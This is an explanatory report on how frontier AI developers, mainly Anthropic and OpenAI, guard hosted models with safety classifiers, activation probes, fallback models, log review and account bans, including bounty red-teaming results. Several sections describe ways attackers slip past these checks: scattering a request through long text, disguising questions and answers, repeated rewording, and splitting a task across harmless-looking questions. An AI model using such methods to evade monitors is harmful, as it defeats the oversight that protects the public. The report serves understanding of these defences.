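# Safety classifiers, restricted access and data-retention rules released with frontier AI models

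## What is released along with a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The model itself consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to turn a user's text into an answer. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. Customers use these models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A developer that releases a model this way also releases a system around it, which determines much of what users can do.

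Frontier models are released with safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse and may be built into the model or placed around it. Developers need them because many of these models' capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program and a thief who wants to exploit it begin with the same question. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers layer several, hoping that an attack must get past all of them. With several layers, it is often unclear which safeguard was responsible when harm occurs anyway or when a biologist's ordinary question is blocked. Working that out requires knowing what each safeguard does and when it acts.

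In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, which made the distinction between a model and what is released with it unusually clear. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the full set of safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards and offered it only to approved users, at first the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in its launch post that the two perform effectively alike in any session where nothing is blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the current versions, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

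### One request, from sign-up to account ban

Suppose someone asks Fable to find a flaw in a web server's code and to write a program that exploits it.

That person first needs an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups, but an account check can leave much about the account holder unknown. In June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

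A prompt filter examines a user's request before the model answers. The filter is usually a safety classifier, a separate and typically much smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a blocked category. Fable's classifiers run on every request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, on everything else the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a block with text she never typed, for instance by attaching a folder of old code that happens to contain an attack tool.

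For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check. First, all traffic is screened by a probe, a simple classifier that runs on the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe needs little extra compute because the model computes those numbers anyway. Traffic the probe flags as suspicious goes to a separate language model trained for the purpose, and the system combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block it. Anthropic modelled the design on its earlier Constitutional Classifiers.

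If the filter lets a request pass, the model itself may still decline. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it turns down dangerous requests, and needs no second system. From outside, a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look the same. Anthropic tells developers in its billing guide for Fable 5 that both are labeled "refusal" and that a separate field identifies the classifier behind a block. When a classifier detects signs that a user may be seeking spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the answer without blocking it by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's own.

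Once the model begins to answer, an exchange classifier judges the output together with the input that led to it, and can stop the answer partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, tells them to discard any text that has already arrived. Watching the whole exchange matters most for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks in many steps. Anthropic ran its cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A filter that checked only the opening prompt would presumably have missed many of them.

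Instead of refusing a blocked request, the system can send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's apps do this automatically and notify the user, and the conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves; otherwise they receive only the refusal and its category. Anthropic currently sends blocked offensive-security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and blocked biology and AI-development requests to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

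How much protection fallback gives depends on the gap in ability between the two models, which was wide for exploit-writing in June 2026. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The person asking about the web server would probably get a reply from Opus, though Opus has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

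The exchange may then be stored in a log, though most users won't notice. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers traffic on its most capable models, although enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). Stored logs allow cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many requests together to find misuse that no single request reveals. For example, an attacker might split one operation into twenty questions, each of which a student could plausibly ask. To detect this, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. Thefts of legitimate customers' logins are also difficult to detect without a view of the traffic, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards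 with our customers* (2026).

Human reviewers work alongside these automated systems. Where they find a pattern of violations, the company can warn the user or close the account.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A safety classifier typically gives each request a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks requests that score at or above a threshold the developer picks. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a classifier whose scores better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

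Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. For example, if harmful requests almost never score below 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 would catch nearly all of them. A developer who wants a safety margin might set the threshold at 0.3 instead, which also blocks the probably harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

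The margin also absorbs some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so an attacker who uses one reaches probably harmless material in the margin but nothing dangerous. This is a good reason to have a margin, but it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be, and a wider one mostly burdens people with legitimate work in the blocked fields. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable sessions triggered a safeguard on average. The rate may vary widely between users, with a security engineer seeing blocks all day and a novelist never seeing one.

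### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take 1,000,000 requests of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average it catches 9.9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless requests, which comes to about 1,000. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

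9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1%.

Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, only about 1% of its flags would be correct, because the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful) is so low. Here it is one in 100,000, while the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. A million requests would therefore produce 10 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce the false flags, but the classifier would then miss more of the 10 harmful requests.

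A second classifier can remove most of the false flags. The cheap classifier passes its roughly 1,010 flags to a slower, more thorough one that would be too expensive to run on all million requests. If the second classifier also catches 99% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 9.8 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, so about half the flags are now correct. The overall catch rate falls from 99% to 98% because a harmful request now gets through if either classifier misses it.

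That improvement assumes that the two classifiers err independently, which is optimistic. Both may flag a harmless lecture on how a famous computer virus worked, for example. Pairing a probe with a language model, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity, presumably helps, since the probe uses activations and the language model uses the conversation, but the overlap in their mistakes would have to be measured.

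People review flags after the second stage because, at five minutes a case, a reviewer would need 84 hours for all 1,010 flags but less than two for the 20 that remain. The usual consequence of a flag is mild because a 1% chance of being right cannot justify closing someone's account, though it may justify an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to billing. To discourage mass attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but says it does so only in categories where it measures few false positives, including biology. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked this way.

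An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. If the developer closes the account after five flags, the attacker's chance drops to 1 − 0.99^5, about 5%, at least until he opens another account. Some of the protection that an observer might credit to the classifier therefore comes from sign-up checks and bans. But false flags cluster too. A security engineer could collect five in a morning, so a sensible ban rule has a person review the case before the account is closed.

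### What remains when the weights are public

Nearly all of this depends on the developer hosting the model on computers it controls. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machines needs no account with the developer, and their requests never pass through its classifiers or logs. Even if the developer published its classifiers with the weights, the user could leave them switched off. The weights still carry the model's refusal training and the limits of its abilities, but anyone able to train the model further can weaken or remove the refusal training.

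Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by November 4. The weights are now on the download site Hugging Face, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* includes instructions for running the model locally. Knowing that the weights would be public, the company removed cyberattack material from the training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it did so for both the general data in the middle phase of training and the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever worked. The company kept general coding tasks.

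Moonshot tested the effect of the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a tool that works four times in five is nearly as good for an attacker as one that works nine times in ten, and that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The removal reversed a small part of the improvement from the new training.

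Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software. The figures give the first claim some support. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, and Moonshot also places K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. But comparing raw ability ignores the closed models' safeguards. Fable's underlying model is extremely good at writing exploits, but an ordinary customer who asks for one is likely to end up with Opus 4.8. An attacker may therefore get much less from a hosted model than it is capable of, whereas public weights give access to nearly all of a model's ability.

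The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that when the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, and the model helped with both without refusing.

Removing training data also weakens the model for everyone. A hospital's security team auditing old software gets the same reduced K3.1 Pro as a criminal, and Moonshot cannot lift a block for the hospital as Anthropic does for Mythos users. It also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, or add a classifier to them if a new kind of misuse appears later.

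## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: how a domain classifier is built and tested

Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers follow a design that Anthropic published in January 2025 and rebuilt a year later. Both versions guard only the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, single jailbreaks that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain. The designers worried less about an occasional harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a person without scientific training can't check the model's answers, so to build a weapon he would need an attack that reliably produces detailed instructions for nearly every question.

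They illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an unguarded model gives the attacker a 95% chance at each. His chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Now suppose that, with safeguards, he gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one for the other 40%, where his chance drops to 50%. His average chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and 0.77^50 is about two in a million. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that he never retries. A patient amateur could ask follow-up questions and repeat failed steps, so the real reduction is probably much smaller. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic's tests count how many of a fixed set of questions one attack can get answered.

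### From written rules to a trained classifier

Building a classifier starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. Anthropic's 2025 blog post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list is much longer and includes school chemistry, batteries, soap and the colours of fireworks. Sharma and colleagues found that they had to spell out the allowed content to keep the classifier from blocking too much.

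The allowed list also contains plainly harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as how to make counterfeit money or ransomware. A chemical-weapons classifier has to learn to let these pass, so refusal training and other safeguards have to stop them.

Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. It uses a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to assist with anything, to write requests in every category of the constitution and to answer them. A second pass removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Language models then augment the data by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which adds examples without changing their meaning. Anthropic also asks a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and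 adds a large pool of harmless requests that contractors collected. When a rule proves wrong, Anthropic can edit the constitution and run the process again, as it did for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

The classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes (trains further) on these examples. The 2025 system had two. The first, a prompt filter, examined the whole request before the model answered and also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model. The second examined only the answer. Because it ran while the answer was still appearing on the user's screen, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful after every token (a word or piece of a word). If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer at that point.

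Training such a streaming classifier involves a choice. Let p_t be its estimate after token t. Anthropic could simply train every p_t to match the correct label for the whole answer, which makes for stable training. In use, however, a single high estimate ends the answer for good, so what matters is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, since only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. Anthropic therefore trained on a blend,

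(1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p_1, …, p_t),

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A streaming classifier can still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts at the point where the output classifier would have stopped each one, and found that 117 already contained harmful information.

### The results of 2025

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app. That was too much for a commercial product, but the prototype let the company test whether the approach could work at all. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate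 that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

One report seemed to show the classifier failing, but Anthropic traced the problem to a server bug. The server had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier correctly flagged the answer.

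The more successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points through their length. The prototype may therefore have held up better than the partial scores suggest, though the test would then provide less evidence about attacks that kept the original question intact.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with the safeguards added one at a time. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered that to 14%, a prompt filter to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training had little effect in this sample, which came from people who were already trying to get past it.

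A second version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained on the chemical-weapons constitution, was nearly deployable. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals on Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

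In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by its classifiers online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end four people had got it to answer all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The demo was easier than real misuse because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker could learn that only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

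### Judging question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack. One gets a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long, otherwise harmless text. The other has the model answer in disguised terms, which the output classifier could not interpret because it never received the question. Government testers in the United States and Britain had also found universal jailbreaks that relied on disguise, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One of their discoveries led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

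Disguising a question gets the attacker worse answers, because a model reasons less well when it has to decode the question and encode its answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

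Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone, then scores each new batch of tokens in the answer with the whole conversation in view. This needed no new training method, because the classifier Anthropic had trained to filter prompts also worked well on exchanges. But a model the size of Haiku now had to process answers that a smaller one had handled before, and the compute needed for the safeguards rose by half.

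### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce computation, Anthropic arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens every exchange, and a larger one judges those it flags. Because a flag from the small classifier causes the user at most a short delay, Anthropic can set the small classifier's threshold very low. The small classifier then flags nearly every attack along with many harmless requests, and the larger one separates the two.

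The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic reaches the large one. If running the large classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a 5.4-fold reduction compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three comes from a newer and better-optimised large classifier. The cascade contributed roughly the remaining factor of two.

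The small classifier ran on every exchange and, by the same calculation, made up about 77% of the total cost. Making it cheaper would therefore save more than sending fewer exchanges to the large classifier.

### The linear probe

Anthropic therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe. For each token, the protected model produces a long list of activations at every layer. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one, a_t, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results along with a constant b:

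z_t = w · a_t + b

The sum z_t, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability:

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 3 to about 95%, and a logit of −3 to about 5%. Training the probe finds w and b and leaves the protected model unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small external classifier, which is a separate language model, would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

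A probe this simple can misfire on a single odd token. Anthropic therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have −4. Without smoothing, the probe would report a probability above 99.9% and the system would react. With smoothing, the average logit is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%, and the system does not react. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88%. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

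The training labels cause a subtler problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two conversations with the same innocent opening, only one of which later turns to nerve agents. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the opening a probability of 50%, although there is nothing wrong with it. Anthropic instead weights each token's error by

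v_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange and τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token with an average logit of −4 then counts about 1,100 times less than one with +3. The probe can give the opening a low score without penalty and save its high scores for the point where the harm appears. In a harmless conversation the same weighting falls on any token with a confidently high score. That is what a developer would want, because one false flag can end the whole answer.

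Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) whose material was not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small external classifier and nearly matched the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used smoothing, weighting and all layers, and removing any of the three made the result worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, which is a reason not to use it alone.

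### Why the combination works better

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the three classifiers' mistakes overlap by comparing how they ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The two external classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe did with the large one. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's use of activations instead of text.

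Anthropic also argues that activations are harder to manipulate than the final output. That is plausible, but the red-teamers' exchanges came from attacks on other systems. An attacker who designs prompts against the probe might do better.

Averaging the probe's logit with the large external classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also stopped more than averaging the logits of the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. The comparison slightly overstates the performance of every pair, because the researchers chose each pair's best weighting on the same data they used to score it. This matters little for the probe and the large classifier, since weighting them equally worked nearly as well as the best weighting.

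The final system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore has the probe score every exchange. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system decides on

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the external classifier gives −5, the result is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, or a probability of about 35%. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have blocked 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

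Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on cyberattack requests and used a language model only when the probe's score was neither very low nor very high. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. They also found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. Anthropic's comparison of probes and external classifiers cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens. The average input in a sample of Claude.ai traffic (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) was about 19,000 tokens, so real conversations can easily exceed that limit.

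Later work has moved beyond the linear probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) kept a version of Anthropic's weighting but added a small memory that the probe updates at each token. They also labelled conversations piece by piece, so that a harmful request and the refusal that follows get different labels. Their probe, built for a model from the developer Reflection AI, caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 monitoring the text. Both figures allow flags on up to 5% of deliberately difficult harmless conversations. These results are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from everyday traffic.

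### The red-teaming contests and their results

Anthropic tested four systems by paying people to break them: an updated copy of the 2025 design, the single exchange classifier, the cascade of two external classifiers, and the final system with the probe. Participants got access to the guarded model and eight target questions about CBRN weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the contest.

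Language models did the grading. For each question, Anthropic had an unguarded model write answers and drew up a rubric from them, a checklist of the key information they contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. If the unguarded model earned ten points on a question, for example, five were enough. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions, which is a looser standard than a universal jailbreak. They report these results:

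| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, updated | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
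| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate falls or holds steady from each row to the next, but the counts are too small to support that ranking. If the exchange classifier were no better than the 2025 design, 226,000 queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, but two or fewer about one time in five. The final system's single vulnerability is even weaker evidence of an improvement over the cascade, because at the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up one vulnerability or none about half the time. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is fairly good evidence that judging question and answer together made attacks harder.

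Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones with their rubrics for practice, and paid more for attacks that answered every question. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the improvement. The number of queries is also a crude measure of effort, because a participant who sends 10,000 small variations of one bad idea makes the system look safer.

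The savings in compute are much clearer. The final system cuts compute by a factor of nearly 30 compared with the 2025 design. The often-quoted 40-fold cut is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares 0.38% in the 2025 paper with 0.05% for the final system, but the two rates come from different constitutions and different samples, and the first had a wide margin of error. An updated copy of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed, by a very large amount, while giving about the same level of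 protection. This matters because a developer can more easily run a safeguard on all of its traffic if it uses little compute.

### What the hours leave out

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took one red-teamer 30 hours, longer than the quickest success against any of the other three systems.

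No participant in the cascade's bounty contest found a universal jailbreak either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may well be stronger than the cascade, but its bounty result can't rule out universal jailbreaks that more skilled people could find.

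*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also reports progress, with the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rising about 40-fold between two unnamed models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) describes a rise from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The seven hours can't be compared directly with the bounty participants' 1,736, because an expert can do very different work in an hour. Anthropic had given government testers unguarded versions of its models, documentation of the safeguards and the classifiers' live scores, which show an attacker how close each attempt came.

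Bounty hours can also mislead in the other direction. Participants knew exactly which questions counted and received feedback on their answers, and a real attacker would have neither advantage. But participants had little reason to continue once an answer had passed with half the detail, whereas a government weapons programme would keep going.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its bounties could simulate. It set a goal of developing an internal method that could match all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is good for testing, but it also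 suggests that a well-funded attacker could automate the search, and that hours of human effort will become a less and less reliable guide to how long a safeguard would last. Google's experience gives no reason to expect probes to do better. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence as they go.

Protection also does not extend beyond the classifier's domain. Davies puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, which is consistent with building the strongest classifiers for only a few subjects. To look for misuse in other domains, Anthropic has since added a check in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this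 check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Because it runs only after Claude answers, it can alert the company but cannot block that answer.

Even within its domain, a classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, and red-teaming the classifier does not reveal which traffic bypasses it. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to the company's risk report, as described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

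## OpenAI's monitors for biology and cybersecurity requests

OpenAI also uses a lightweight classifier to select traffic for a slower model, but this classifier has a simpler task than Anthropic's probe. It detects only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, checks the content against a written policy. OpenAI may review accounts that repeatedly trigger the system and, in serious cases, ban them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the design as of September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

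### From topic to verdict

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why his cell cultures keep dying after he infects them with a respiratory virus. A topic classifier flags the conversation as biology, as it might also flag homework on cell division. A reasoning model then assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. It would probably block this response, because OpenAI restricts help that makes dual-use lab work easier and gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example. In cybersecurity, the monitor restricts attacks that chain several exploits and large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities, except for users in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

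These restrictions go further than Astra's refusal training, so the monitor can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. OpenAI trains the monitor and the model separately so that they make fewer of the same mistakes.

Some topic classifiers read the text, and others, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, are probes that read Astra's activations. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning model. The probes can help catch disguised requests. An attacker might fool a classifier that reads text by phrasing a virology question as a cooking problem, but Astra has to work out the real meaning in order to help, so its activations may reveal the topic. A disguised request that no topic classifier flags never reaches the reasoning model.

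For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs probes on Astra's activations while it writes. When the probes detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In Anthropic's 2025 design, one high score ended the answer for good. With a pause, a false alarm only makes the user wait briefly, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold. But activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

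### Review of accounts

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is more concerned about a long series of dangerous answers than about a single one. An attacker may spread the series across sessions, accounts and tools.

An account that passes a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, invite the user to apply for verified access, remove the account's access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or close it. A business that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

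OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so it can also switch a risky account to a stricter setting. Under the stricter cyber setting, the model declines most of the dual-use requests that it allows under the standard one. Two people can therefore send the same question to the same weights and get different answers, even if no monitor blocks either of them. Anyone investigating a wrongful refusal would need to know the account's setting as well as the text of the request.

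### What a rating of High or Critical requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, rates models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without step-by-step help:

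- find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI has expanded its safeguards as its models' capability ratings have risen. In June 2025, as its models approached a High rating in biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. GPT-5.2 kept largely the same protections as GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, as AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reported. OpenAI introduced the system that pauses answers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

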